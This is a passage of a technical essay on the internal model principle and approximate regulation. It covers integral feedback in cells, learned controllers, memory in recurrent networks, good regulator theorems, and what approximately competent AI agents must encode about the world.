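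The better description depends on how fast B changes compared with C. If B changes slowly, it acts as a leaky integrator, and the cell responds before it adapts. If the enzymes acting on B are much faster, B follows C almost immediately. The same steep curve then provides high gain with little memory, and it suppresses the initial response as well as the final error.

Feedback without a steep response does much less. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, describes a synthetic circuit in which a protein represses its own gene. The input u is the number of copies of the gene, and the amount of protein y obeys

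dy/dt = Mu/(1 + Ly) − δy

With weak repression, the output y is proportional to the number of gene copies u. With strong repression, it is proportional to √u, so doubling the number of gene copies still raises the output by 41 per cent. Measurements on at least 200,000 cells at each of three repression strengths agreed with these predictions. As repression strengthened, the slope of output against input on a log-log plot fell from near 1 to near 0.5.

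Steeper repression would lower the slope further. If production fell in proportion to 1/yⁿ, the slope would be 1/(n + 1). To keep the output within 2 per cent after a 20 per cent rise in the input, n would have to be more than 8.

One adapting response may not be enough to tell feedback with memory from feedback without it. When its surroundings become saltier, yeast makes glycerol to restore its internal pressure. *A systems biology analysis of long and short-term memories* discusses an earlier model in which glycerol production is proportional to the pressure change a short time before. The model reproduces some of the published data without an integrator, but it implies that earlier stress does not affect later responses. Experiments with repeated shocks can test this. Sontag cites other work on yeast that traced its adaptation to a single integrator.

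### Does a feedforward circuit contain an internal model?

Ma and colleagues treat feedforward as a separate mechanism, because B responds to the input and not to the output. Yet a simple linear version contains an integrator. Let u be the input, b the repressor and y the output's departure from its usual level:

db/dt = u − b,  dy/dt = u − b − y

After a step in u, the output rises, b catches up with u, and y returns to zero. Now define w = b − y. Subtracting the equations gives

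dw/dt = y

So w is a running total of the output error, and at rest it equals the input. This total appears only in a combination of the two molecules, which the change of coordinates in Sontag's 2003 theorem allows. By that theorem's definition, the circuit contains an internal model.

Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, similarly find that in networks of any size, every structure capable of adaptation implements a form of integral control, sometimes with several integrals working together. Sontag accepts that, under suitable assumptions, a change of coordinates reveals integral feedback in adapting systems. But he warns that the new coordinates can hide the actual wiring, so their practical meaning for biologists is not always clear.

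An engineer would object that the integrator depends on two paths matching. If the repressor is slightly too strong, so that dy/dt = u − (1 + δ)b − y, the output settles at −δu and the equation for w becomes

dw/dt = (1 + δ)y + δw

This is an approximate integrator. The error and the model's inaccuracy are both proportional to δ, much as in the receptor example. If something else removes the output at an extra rate v, y settles at −v and does not recover. An integrator driven by the output alone would correct for both changes. The feedforward circuit therefore has an internal model in Sontag's sense, but it lacks the structural stability that Francis and Wonham required.

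Real feedforward circuits can still adapt well. In another synthetic circuit that Sontag describes, the output is proportional to u/(1 + Ku). At Ku = 10, doubling the input raises the output by only 5 per cent.

In the search by Ma and colleagues, feedforward circuits adapted better than feedback circuits, but in 2009 the team knew of no clear natural example of good adaptation by feedforward. They suggest this may be because the response becomes steeper when several molecules must act together, and a steeper response helps an integrator but spoils the proportionality that feedforward requires.

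### Integrators that leak as cells grow

Growing cells dilute their contents, so a total stored as an amount of protein fades. Synthetic biologists encountered this problem when they built integrators on purpose. Their main design, the antithetic controller, uses two proteins that inactivate each other. The cell makes the first at a constant rate μ and the second at a rate θy, proportional to the output. Mutual inactivation removes equal amounts of both, so the difference z between them obeys

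dz/dt = μ − θy − γz

where γ is the dilution rate. Without dilution, z is an exact integrator and the output settles at μ/θ. With dilution, z is a leaky integrator with leak rate γ, and the output falls short by a fraction γz/μ.

Suppose z has to be 1,000 molecules. In a bacterium that divides every half hour, dilution removes about 1,390 of them an hour. To keep the error within 5 per cent, the cell has to make about 28,000 molecules of the first protein an hour. A cell that divides once a day has to make only about 580 an hour.

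Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built this controller in *E. coli*. They chose two stable proteins because unstable molecules would add to the leak. In their simulations, the error stayed below 5 per cent for some parameter ranges at the dilution rates of bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells.

They then tested the real circuit by switching on an enzyme that destroys the regulated protein. The output hardly changed under several conditions, though in most of them it fell by more than 40 per cent when there was no feedback. Adaptation was near-perfect over only about a threefold range of output levels. Beyond that range, the error was noticeable but still smaller than without feedback. In another version, the controller kept the growth rate itself steady when the temperature fell from 37 °C to 30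 °C.

Aoki and colleagues also proved that, in cells with random molecular noise, a controller must contain an antithetic pair if it is to bring the average output exactly to its target in every network it can stabilize. Their own circuit contains the pair but is not exact, because dilution violates the conditions of the ideal design.

Designers can reduce the error without stopping the leak. Qian, Grunberg and Del Vecchio (2018), in *Multi-Time-Scale Biomolecular 'quasi-Integral' Controllers for Set-Point Regulation and Trajectory Tracking*, use a leaky integrator and separate the speeds of the controller's reactions. Under certain technical conditions, the designer can make the tracking error as small as desired. This is practical regulation with an approximate memory. It is possible because a designer who cannot lower the leak rate a can still raise the ratio m/a by increasing m, the rate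 at which the controller accumulates errors.

Natural circuits face similar limits. *Imperfect robustness and adaptation of metabolic networks* identifies gene regulation as integral or nearly integral control, but finds that it should rarely produce perfect adaptation.

### Steps and changing signals

Nearly all these results concern disturbances that change once and then stay constant. The internal model of a constant is a single stored number, and any slowly changing quantity that responds to the error can store that number approximately. A cell that had to cancel a daily rhythm would need an oscillator with nearly the right period, which is a much more specific structure. So the fact that selection often produces integrators is weak evidence that it would also produce more complicated models.

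Even in chemotaxis, the signal is constant only in the laboratory. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that integral feedback guarantees a return to rest only if the input stays constant, whereas a swimming bacterium changes its own input. If the methylation level has to rise at a steady rate v to keep up with increasing attractant, the equation for M gives

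A = A* − v/b

The activity stays below its resting level for as long as the bacterium keeps swimming into richer surroundings. A second integrator could remove this error, but the error is useful to the bacterium because lower activity makes it turn less often, so it keeps swimming towards the food.

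## Controllers learned from finite data

Training, like evolution, selects a controller for how well it performs in the situations it encounters. Exact regulation is defined over infinite time, but every training run is finite, so no run can distinguish an exact controller from one that would drift off target much later.

### What a finite run can select for

Suppose a controller has to remember a number for 100 time units, without feedback to correct it, and passes if the stored value stays within 1 per cent. A memory with leak rate a keeps a fraction e^(−at) of its starting value, so it passes if

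e^(−100a) ≥ 0.99

This allows a perfect memory, as well as one that leaks or grows at a rate of up to about 0.0001. The differences appear only later. After 10,000 time units, the memory with the largest permitted leak holds 37 per cent of its starting value, while the one with the largest permitted growth holds 2.7 times its starting value.

For small tolerances, the largest permitted leak rate is roughly the tolerance divided by the length of the run, so it falls as the run gets longer but stays above zero for any finite run.

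If training penalizes the squared error instead of counting passes, a smaller leak always lowers the penalty slightly. Relative to the square of the stored value, the average penalty over the run is about (100a)²/3, or 0.00003 at a leak rate of 0.0001. The slope of this penalty drives the leak down, but it shrinks in proportion to the leak rate. Once the slope is smaller than the random variation between batches of training data, the leak rate stops improving.

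The same arithmetic applies to an oscillator. If its frequency is wrong by Δ radians per time unit, its signal is wrong by about Δt times its amplitude after a time t. To stay within 1 per cent for 100 time units, the frequency must again be accurate to about 0.0001 radians per time unit.

These limits apply to memories that run without correction. Feedback loosens them considerably, as it did for the thermostat that kept a delayed room within 0.01 degrees with a leak rate of 0.105 per hour. In that loop the leak causes a constant error instead of a growing one, so a longer training run would not require a smaller leak.

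### Fitting the internal model while the controller runs

Some controllers keep collecting data during operation and use it to fit their internal model. *The Chicken-Egg Dilemma and the Robustness Issue in Nonlinear Output Regulation* (Bin and Marconi, 2018) gives an example of why a designer might need this. The disturbance is a sinusoid, but the control that holds the error at zero has to match another variable in the plant, which obeys a slightly nonlinear oscillator equation. Large enough starting values can make that variable chaotic, however weak the nonlinearity. Knowing the exosystem then helps little in finding the internal model. Bin and Marconi suggest learning the required signal with flexible function classes, such as neural networks, and interpreting any remaining regulation error as prediction error.

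*Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*, by Bin, Bernard and Marconi, turns this idea into a theorem. Their controller works as follows:

1. A bank of stable filters receives the control u and obeys dη/dt = Fη + Gu. Its state η is a fading record of recent control.
2. When the error is zero, some function γ gives the present control from this record, so that u = γ(η). Such a function exists if there are enough filters, but engineers have no general method for calculating it.
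3. At intervals, a fitting algorithm takes samples of η and u and picks, from a class of functions that the designer chose, the one that best predicts u from η.
4. Between updates, the controller uses the fitted function to anticipate how the required control is about to change.

In effect, the controller learns to predict its present command from its earlier ones. While the error is large, these commands are poor examples of the ones it will need, but they become better examples as regulation improves.

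Let ε* be the prediction error of the best function in the class, measured on the signals that would hold the regulation error at zero. Bin, Bernard and Marconi prove that, if one of the controller's gains is high enough,

limsup |e(t)| ≤ α limsup |ε*(t)|

where α is a constant that may differ from one run to another. If the class contains γ itself, ε* is zero and regulation is exact. Otherwise the long-run error is at most proportional to what the best available model fails to predict.

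Although accurate prediction ensures a small error, a small error is not evidence that the fitted model predicts accurately. The same theorem guarantees that the designer can make the error as small as desired by raising that gain, "no matter how wrong" the model is.

Bin, Bernard and Marconi tested the design in a simulation by making a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, follow a triangular wave. The controller was not given the wave's frequency or the oscillator's damping. It had six filters, and the fitted function was a polynomial in their states. The table compares its largest settled error with that of the same controller without an internal model.

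| Terms in the polynomial | Coefficients to fit | Reduction in largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | More than 15 times |
| Linear and cubic | 62 | More than 120 times |
| Linear, cubic and fifth-order | 314 | More than 200 times |

Most of the benefit came from the first 62 coefficients. The larger models also took longer to settle, because each coefficient has to converge.

However long this controller runs, it still learns from finite data. It updated its model every tenth of a second and multiplied the weight of all earlier samples by 0.99 each time, so it relied mainly on about the last ten seconds. It also used regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the fit stable when the data are not varied enough. Bin, Bernard and Marconi point out that such a penalty can pull the coefficients away from their correct values even when the class contains the exact model.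 Reducing the penalty can make this bias small, but the fit then depends more on varied data.

The theorem allows the function class to be a neural network, but it assumes that the fitting algorithm returns the best function in the class and that small changes in the data change the result only slightly. Gradient descent on a neural network guarantees neither. Without these assumptions, a small error at high gain is still guaranteed, but the link between prediction error and regulation error is not.

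### Gaussian processes

A designer can avoid choosing a polynomial in advance by using Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown function from stored samples. The method assumes that nearby inputs give similar outputs, and it provides an uncertainty for every prediction. *Data-driven Output Regulation via Gaussian Processes and Luenberger Internal Models* (Gentilini, Bin and Marconi, 2022) replaces the polynomial with this method.

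Their guarantee is probabilistic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run error stays below a bound that falls as the samples cover the relevant filter states more densely. It does not fall to zero, because measurement noise sets a floor proportional to

√(2 ln(N/δ)) × σ² / (κ + σ²)

where N is the number of samples, σ² is the variance of the noise and κ is the variance that the designer assumed for the unknown function. With 200 samples and the simulation's values of σ² = 0.01 and κ = 1, this expression is about 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee multiplies it by an unknown constant, so it limits how the error scales and does not predict its size. In the simulation, which repeated the triangular-wave problem with 50, 100 and 200 samples, the largest error was more than 100 times smaller than with a linear model.

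Harry, Guay and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation*, combine a Gaussian process with high-gain feedback:

u = −k(e² + 1)e + μ(η)

Here μ is the learned prediction, whose size the controller caps. The controller starts with no data, so it first runs on high gain alone. As with the plain thermostat, this produces roughly the right control, and the Gaussian process then learns a model using that control as training data.

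Harry and colleagues prove that the error ends up within a bound that depends on the accuracy of the learned function. In a test on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the predictions were poor for the first four seconds and then improved markedly. Of the two gains they used, 500 and 700, the higher gave the smaller error. They also argue that the bound shrinks as data accumulate, but the controller in the test kept only the ten most recent samples, so this argument doesn't show that its error would keep shrinking.

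Other recent designs also give up exactness. *Data-driven Internal Model Control for Output Regulation* (2025) describes exact nonlinear regulation as challenging even when the plant is known. It aims instead for regulation up to a chosen order k, using an internal model that can generate products of up to k exosystem signals. For a sinusoidal disturbance, this means modelling the harmonics up to the kth. In *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation*, Braatz (2026) argues that adaptive internal models have structural limitations and pursues robust regulation without adaptation. The plants considered are ones in which the control may act on the output through any number of intermediate stages.

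### Memory in trained recurrent networks

In all these designs, an engineer set aside part of the controller for the internal model, and learning only filled it in. Recurrent neural networks are a better test of what training itself selects for, because they carry a hidden state from one step to the next and nobody specifies in advance what that state should store.

A network needs a continuous attractor to hold a continuous value exactly. This is a connected set of resting states, one for each value, that attracts nearby states. The running total of integral control has such a set when the error is zero. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) explains that this produces memory because the effect of a push off the set dies out, while a push along the set has a lasting effect.

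Continuous attractors are fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two neurons that inhibit each other. If w is the strength of the inhibition, their activities obey

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁)

When w is exactly 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is at rest, provided neither activity is negative. The pair can therefore store any value of v = x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. For other values of w, subtracting the equations gives

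dv/dt = −(1 − w)v

as long as neither neuron falls silent. A weight of 0.9999 thus turns the perfect memory into a leaky one with a leak rate of 0.0001, just low enough to pass the test of 100 time units. With a weight slightly above 1, v grows until one neuron is silent, and in the long run the pair can store only two values.

Either change destroys the continuous line of resting states. The sum x₁ + x₂ still returns to its resting value at a rate of about 2 per time unit, while v changes thousands of times more slowly, so the state moves quickly to a line close to the old one and then drifts slowly along it.

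Neil Fenichel proved that if a continuous attractor is bounded and nearby states approach it at a definite rate, any sufficiently small, smooth change in the equations leaves an attracting set of the same shape close by. The state drifts along this set at a speed proportional to the change. Ságodi and colleagues prove a converse. If the drift is never faster than a speed η, the equations can be changed by at most η to produce an exact continuous attractor. The drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from a perfect memory. The average error after a time t is at most t times the greatest drift speed, so the drift speed also limits how much the network forgets.

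Gradient descent is very unlikely to set a weight to exactly 1, so a trained network should at best end up near a continuous attractor. To test this, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks. In one, the network had to track an animal's head direction from its angular velocity. In the other, it had to remember the angle of a target on a circle until it could respond. They used five types of network in three sizes, with ten networks of each kind, and added noise to the hidden state during training.

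In every solution examined, the hidden state contained a slow, attracting set with the same shape as the variable the network had to store, usually a ring. None was an exact continuous attractor. Most rings had a limited number of stable resting points with unstable ones between them, so a stored angle drifted slowly to the nearest stable point. In a less common type of solution, the state kept circulating slowly and the network eventually lost the angle altogether.

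On the head-direction task, memory errors stayed within the limit set by the drift speed during the 256 steps of a training run. After that, networks that had performed equally well could behave very differently, depending on how many stable points they had. With eight evenly spaced stable points, for example, a stored angle can drift by up to 22.5 degrees, compared with 5.6 degrees for 32 points. These differences were largely due to chance, because training had selected only for slow drift over 256 steps.

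These results support the idea that approximate performance selects for an approximate model, but the set-up favoured that outcome. Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that training noise ensured the slow sets were attracting, and that the networks' linear outputs ruled out some other kinds of memory, such as ones based on oscillators. More importantly for regulation, the networks received no error signal. Once the target had disappeared, the input contained no information about the angle, so no amount of gain could have replaced memory.

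### Looking inside controllers trained with feedback

A network in a feedback loop does have that alternative, so experiments on trained controllers bear most directly on the internal model principle. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examines networks that learned to act in simulated environments. Once a network has identified its task, its hidden state settles into a cycle whose shape depends on the task. If the experimenters disturb the hidden state or the environment, the cycle soon recovers.

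This closed loop resembles the oscillator in an internal model, but it doesn't prove that the network contains one. The network's surroundings also repeat, and a network with no rhythm of its own would trace a closed loop if its inputs repeated. To find out whether the network generates the rhythm itself, an experimenter has to cut the feedback and see whether the rhythm continues.

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) comes closer to a standard regulation problem. It trains a network of 100 linear units to steer a cursor after a target that moves as a sum of two sinusoids along each axis. Because the units are linear, the eigenvalues of the network's recurrent dynamics would show directly whether it can oscillate at the target's frequencies by itself. The study also trains networks outside the loop to copy the outputs of a network that has already learned the task.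 Copies trained on random noise instead of realistic inputs controlled the cursor badly or made the loop unstable. Training on correct outputs is therefore not enough if the inputs differ from those the controller will meet.

A brief literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied delay, feedback rate or permitted gain and then looked for the disturbance's dynamics inside the trained controller. Such an experiment would test the theory directly, because these three factors determine whether high gain can replace a model.

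The heated room would do as the plant. Suppose a recurrent network controls dx/dt = u + d and receives only the error, after a delay. The disturbance is a sinusoid with a period of two hours, an amplitude of up to 1 degree an hour and random timing, and the error has to stay within 0.01 degrees. A controller without memory needs a gain of about 100, which is stable only if the delay is shorter than 57 seconds. With a six-minute delay, the controller needs high gain near the disturbance's frequency and much lower gain elsewhere. One that meets the tolerance is

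C(s) = 5 + 10s/(s² + 2as + ω²)

with a no larger than about 0.052 per hour. This is a plain thermostat with a slightly damped oscillator added. If its input stays at zero, its oscillation takes at least 13 hours, or between six and seven cycles, to halve.

Control theory therefore predicts that networks that succeed with a delay of six minutes should contain an oscillator, while those trained with a delay of less than about a minute may or may not. After training, the experimenter would hold the network's input at zero error and record whether its output kept swinging with a period of two hours. The experimenter could also measure how fast a disturbance to the network's hidden state fades. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar measurement by adding a little noise to the hidden state and recording how much of the effect remains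 after each step. If the network in the room took one step a minute, the noise in its oscillator should fade by less than 0.1 per cent per step.

The experimenter can also run the test by varying the feedback rate or the gain. If the network reads the sensor at intervals and holds its output in between, a plain gain of 100 is stable only when the readings are less than 72 seconds apart. If the experimenter instead limits how strongly the output may respond to a sudden change in the error, an oscillator should appear once that limit falls well below 100, even without a delay.

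Retraining the network with a different disturbance period would help rule out an unrelated rhythm, because a model of the disturbance should change frequency to match. Finding an oscillator in a network trained without delay would not contradict the theory, which implies only that such a network doesn't need one. If a network met the tolerance with a six-minute delay, but its output stopped oscillating as soon as its input was held at zero, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

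## What counts as an approximate model

The experiment proposed for the heated room would test for a model by checking whether a network can keep producing the right signal without input. Researchers also define models in other ways, and a controller that makes small errors can have a model under one definition but not another. The most general version of the internal model principle is a good place to start because its proof is short enough to show exactly what an error disturbs.

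### The abstract principle

Wonham later restated the principle using only sets and functions, and a textbook he wrote with Cai includes this version. Alfred Harwood, who works on the theory of agents, explains it in plain terms in *The Internal Model Principle*. Time advances in steps, and the combined state of the controller and its surroundings determines the combined state at the next step. Some combined states are good, such as those in which the room is at 20 °C. The theorem has three main assumptions:

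- The system has reached a set of good states that it never leaves.
- While the state is good, the controller evolves by itself, so its next state depends only on its present one. The reasoning is that a controller driven by error receives no signal when there is no error.
- Any two different combined states in the set eventually lead to different controller states.

Each controller state therefore occurs with only one state of the surroundings. If two different combined states contained the same controller state, the controller's next state would be the same in both cases, and so would every later one, because the controller evolves by itself. The third assumption rules this out.

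Anyone who knows the controller's state can therefore work out the state of the surroundings, now and at every later step. In the room with a running total, for example, a total of −1 means a heat loss of 500 watts, and −3 means 1,500 watts.

A reader of *The Internal Model Principle* asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but said the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions. If Harwood is right, the theorem's value depends on how closely real controllers meet them.

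Baltieri and colleagues separate the assumptions further and show that the first two already make the controller a simplified model of the whole loop, including the controller itself. To get a model of the environment alone, they need each environment state to occur with exactly one state of the plant and controller, an assumption they find hard to motivate. A tolerance can easily violate this assumption. For example, with the cheap thermostat that switches at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, the same heat loss occurs with every temperature in between.

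### Rounding small errors to zero

Harwood's main worry about these assumptions is that real errors never quite reach zero. Isidori and Marconi's limiting motions do not resolve this, because the abstract theorem works with bare sets, which have no defined distance, so it cannot use limits.

Any remaining error undermines the second assumption. Two thermostats may store the same total but measure slightly different errors, so their totals differ at the next step. Harwood's tentative fix is to count small errors as zero, which works only if such differences stay small.

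Suppose that the errors can push two controllers in the same state apart by at most δ in one step, and that the controller's own rule multiplies existing differences by at most L. After n steps, the two controllers differ by at most

δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

If the difference between two nearby states doubles at each step, as it does in some simple chaotic systems, an error of one millionth exceeds a tenth after 17 steps. Making the error a thousand times smaller delays this by only ten steps. If the difference halves instead, errors of one millionth at every step never add up to more than two millionths, so rounding is harmless.

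Running totals and oscillators lie between these cases because they preserve differences. Errors of one millionth per step then take about 100,000 steps to add up to a tenth. A memory that must store different heat losses indefinitely cannot shrink all differences, since it would end up storing the same value for every heat loss.

The same bound gives an approximate version of the theorem. Suppose that any two situations worth distinguishing lead to controller states at least 0.1 apart within N steps. If errors alone could not produce a gap that large in N steps, the two situations cannot have started from the same controller state. When δ is one millionth, this argument works for N up to 16 if differences double at each step, for N below 100,000 if they stay the same, and for any N if they halve.

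This repair fails when the gain is high because a small error then has a large effect. With k = 100, a change of 0.02 degrees in the error changes the heating by 1,000 watts, so δ is as large as the signal the controller has to produce.

Rounding the controller's memory to fixed intervals causes a different problem. Suppose all stored values between 0.3 and 0.4 count as the same, and the stored value shrinks by 5 per cent at each step. A value of 0.31 then becomes 0.2945, and 0.39 becomes 0.3705. The two values are now closer together but in different intervals, so the rounded memory has no definite next state. Andrews and colleagues avoid this by bounding the distance between the model's signal and the disturbance.

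### Springs, rocks and accidental matches

Even where the theorem applies exactly, its conclusion may mean little. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that systems with no model in the ordinary sense can satisfy the theorem's conditions. One of his examples is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length corresponds one to one with the height of the ground, and it stops changing once the ground is level. But nobody could use the spring to simulate the ground ahead, because it responds only to the ground beneath the wheel.

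The plain thermostat resembles this spring. Its output matches the heat loss only because the present error keeps it there. If a model had to work without continuing influence from its surroundings, neither the thermostat nor the spring would count as one.

That requirement does not exclude Thobani's other example, a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. Later waves do not move it. The rock's position records the first wave and its radioactivity acts as a clock, so together they determine the height of the present wave. If an observer groups the rock's states by the wave that accompanies them, the groups match the waves one to one, so the rock models the waves by the abstract principle's criteria.

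The same recipe works for any predictable environment if the supposed controller contains a clock that never repeats and a record of the environment's starting state. Thobani rejects such models because nothing uses them and because identifying the groups may require an infinitely long list of clock states. The second reason is weak for the rock, because in Harwood's retelling it is enough to know whether the number of hours elapsed is even or odd. The objection therefore rests mainly on the first reason. For Thobani, a genuine model makes predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

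The rock already matches the waves exactly, so a tolerance does not make it a worse example. But when the observer cannot regroup states at will, a tolerance admits more accidental matches. Suppose an unrelated machine repeats a cycle about once a day. Its period must be exactly 24 hours to match a daily temperature swing forever. If it only has to stay within 1 per cent of a cycle for ten days, any period within 86 seconds of 24 hours will do. If it has to stay within 10 per cent for one day, any period from about 21.8 to 26.7 hours will do. If the tolerance is as large as the swing, even a constant value would count as a match.

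Longer observation makes such coincidences rarer, but intervening is a more effective way to rule them out. Unlike a thermostat's running total, the unrelated machine does not respond when an experimenter changes the heat loss, and changing the machine does not affect the heating.

### The good regulator theorem

Many discussions of models in minds and machines cite an older result by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their theorem, a regulator responds to a system's state S with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes vary least, as measured by their entropy:

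H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. It does not measure whether the outcome is desirable, so a heater that always left the room at 10 °C would score perfectly.

A regulator is not optimal if it responds to the same system state with different actions that lead to different outcomes, because it could lower the entropy of its outcomes by always choosing the action that leads to the more common one. In any given state, then, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them. If it keeps only one, its action is a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators exist, but call them "unnecessarily complex".

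This definition is very weak. Thobani imagines a golf course where the ground slopes so that every putt lands in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its constant angle is technically a function of the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of that position.

The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state, a restriction that Harwood tries to relax in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A thermostat that senses the heat loss would fit the original theorem well, but the internal model principle has to exclude it. Conant and Ashby regard control by error as inferior because they think it can never remove all variation in the outcome. This is reasonable for unpredictable disturbances, since the controller can respond only after an error occurs. But a controller that acts on a running total of the error eventually removes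 all the error caused by a steady heat loss.

If performance is slightly below the optimum, the proof no longer shows that the action is a function of the state. Suppose the best possible regulator always produces the same outcome, while another produces it 99 per cent of the time and one other outcome the rest of the time. The second regulator's entropy is only 0.08 bits, but it may be acting at random in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. If the system is in one state 99 per cent of the time, a regulator that always takes the same action can perform equally well. That regulator still counts as a model under the definition, although it contains no information about the system.

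### A model forced by limited memory

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the original theorem doesn't show that a regulator reconstructs the system's state internally. He gives four conditions under which it must store a more substantial model:

- The regulator makes the best decisions possible, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
- Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator has to store what it needs from the first until it decides.
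- It stores as little information as possible.
- The second round determines which of many decision problems it faces. Whenever two sets of first-round data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one problem has a different best decision for each.

Under these conditions, the regulator's memory is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first round of information. If the regulator stored the same thing for two different sets of probabilities, it would make the wrong decision in some problem. If it distinguished between data that implied the same probabilities, it would store more than necessary.

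A simple bet shows what happens when decisions are only nearly optimal. A trader sees today's weather data and tomorrow can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the following night is freezing. The price is random, between zero and £1. The best policy is to buy whenever the price is below the probability of a freezing night, so an optimal trader has to remember that probability exactly.

If the remembered probability is wrong by r, the average loss is r²/2 pounds per offer. With only ten evenly spaced values, the trader is never wrong by more than 0.05 and loses at most 0.125 pence per offer on average. With a hundred values, the average loss is at most 0.00125 pence. Allowing a small loss therefore permits a coarser model, and the trader has a reason to use one because it must also store as little as possible. In this example, though, the memory still has to hold a good approximation of the probability.

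An ordinary thermostat does not meet Wentworth's conditions. It has one target, so it does not face many different decision problems. Its sensor also keeps supplying new information, which reduces the need to store anything.

### Models attributed by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The observer first chooses which combined states of agent and environment are good, then picks a regulating set, a non-empty set of good states that the system never leaves once inside. The observer interprets an agent in a given state as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the regulating set. These attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings. The readings rule out some possibilities,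 though the agent may also forget information.

The model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the beliefs attributed to it never change. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue.

Their theorem allows errors because the good states can form a band, as in their example of a thermostat that keeps the temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C. But the temperature must never leave the band. If the room always fell to 18.9 °C on one night every year, no regulating set would exist for that band, and the theorem would not apply.

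The model an observer attributes to a plain thermostat depends on which regulating set the observer chooses. Suppose the thermostat has a gain of 100, its only state is its latest reading, and the room steadily loses or gains up to 500 watts of heat. If the observer includes every situation with an error of at most 0.01 degrees, a reading identifies the temperature, but the heat loss could be anywhere within its limits. If the observer includes only situations in which the room has settled, each reading occurs with exactly one heat loss, so the same thermostat appears to contain an exact model of the heat loss.

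In their Bayesian reading of the principle, Baltieri and colleagues similarly interpret each controller state as a belief that the rest of the loop is in one of the states that can occur with that controller state. But they require the controller to run by itself while regulation succeeds. If small errors keep influencing the controller, their theorem no longer applies, and it doesn't measure how closely the interpretation holds. Virgo and colleagues don't require this, and as a result they accept trivial models.

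### Two thermostats compared

These definitions give different results for two controllers from the idealized room without delay. One is a plain thermostat with k = 100, and the other is a leaky integrator with k = 5, m = 10 and a leak rate of 0.105 per hour. When the room steadily loses 500 watts, both leave an error of 0.01 degrees and supply exactly 500 watts once the temperature settles. The table applies each definition of a model on its own, whether or not the controller meets the conditions of the corresponding theorem.

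| What a model has to do | Plain thermostat | Leaky integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Match the surroundings while running by itself (Baltieri and colleagues) | No | Approximately, for a limited time |
| Make the action a function of the system's state (Conant and Ashby) | Yes, once settled | Yes, once settled |
| Store the probabilities of the system's states (Wentworth) | No | Yes, once settled |
| Support consistent attributed beliefs (Virgo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
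| Make predictions that guide behaviour (Thobani) | No | Arguably, for steady heat losses |

Both thermostats qualify under definitions based on how the controller and its surroundings vary together, but only the leaky integrator qualifies, at least approximately, under definitions that require the controller to store something.

Stating how closely an approximate controller's stored signal matches the required signal, and for how long, is more informative than stating whether the controller contains a model. At a leak rate of 0.105, the leaky integrator's output stays within 15 per cent of the required heating for an hour without feedback. At a leak rate of 0.010, it stays within 2 per cent for an hour and within 22 per cent for a day.

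## What approximately competent AI agents must encode

Unlike a thermostat, which has one target, an AI agent is given many different tasks. Several recent theorems derive what an agent must encode from this variety. The internal model principle assumes perfect performance, but these theorems assume only that the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable result, is small. The model they recover consists of the probabilities of each outcome after each action in each state of the environment.

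### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision and has to go on deciding well after somebody changes the conditions. Suppose a machine fails on 30 per cent of days. Each morning the agent predicts whether it will fail, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An experimenter then sabotages the machine on a random fraction q of days, and tells the agent q but not which days. The machine now fails with probability

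q + 0.3(1 − q)

An agent with no regret changes its prediction from "works" to "fails" at q = 0.286, where this probability passes one half. Anyone who knows this value of q can calculate the 30 per cent from it without seeing the machine.

Allowing regret makes the calculated failure rate less precise. If the agent's expected score may fall 0.05 short of the best, it can predict either way when the probability of failure is between 0.475 and 0.525. Its prediction may then change anywhere from q = 0.25 to q = 0.32, so the calculated failure rate may be anywhere from 26 to 33 per cent.

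Richens and Everitt prove a general version for networks of variables that affect one another. If an agent's regret stays below δ for a large enough set of changes to the environment, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of that environment. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some weak causal links. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions whose regret is proportional to the model's error.

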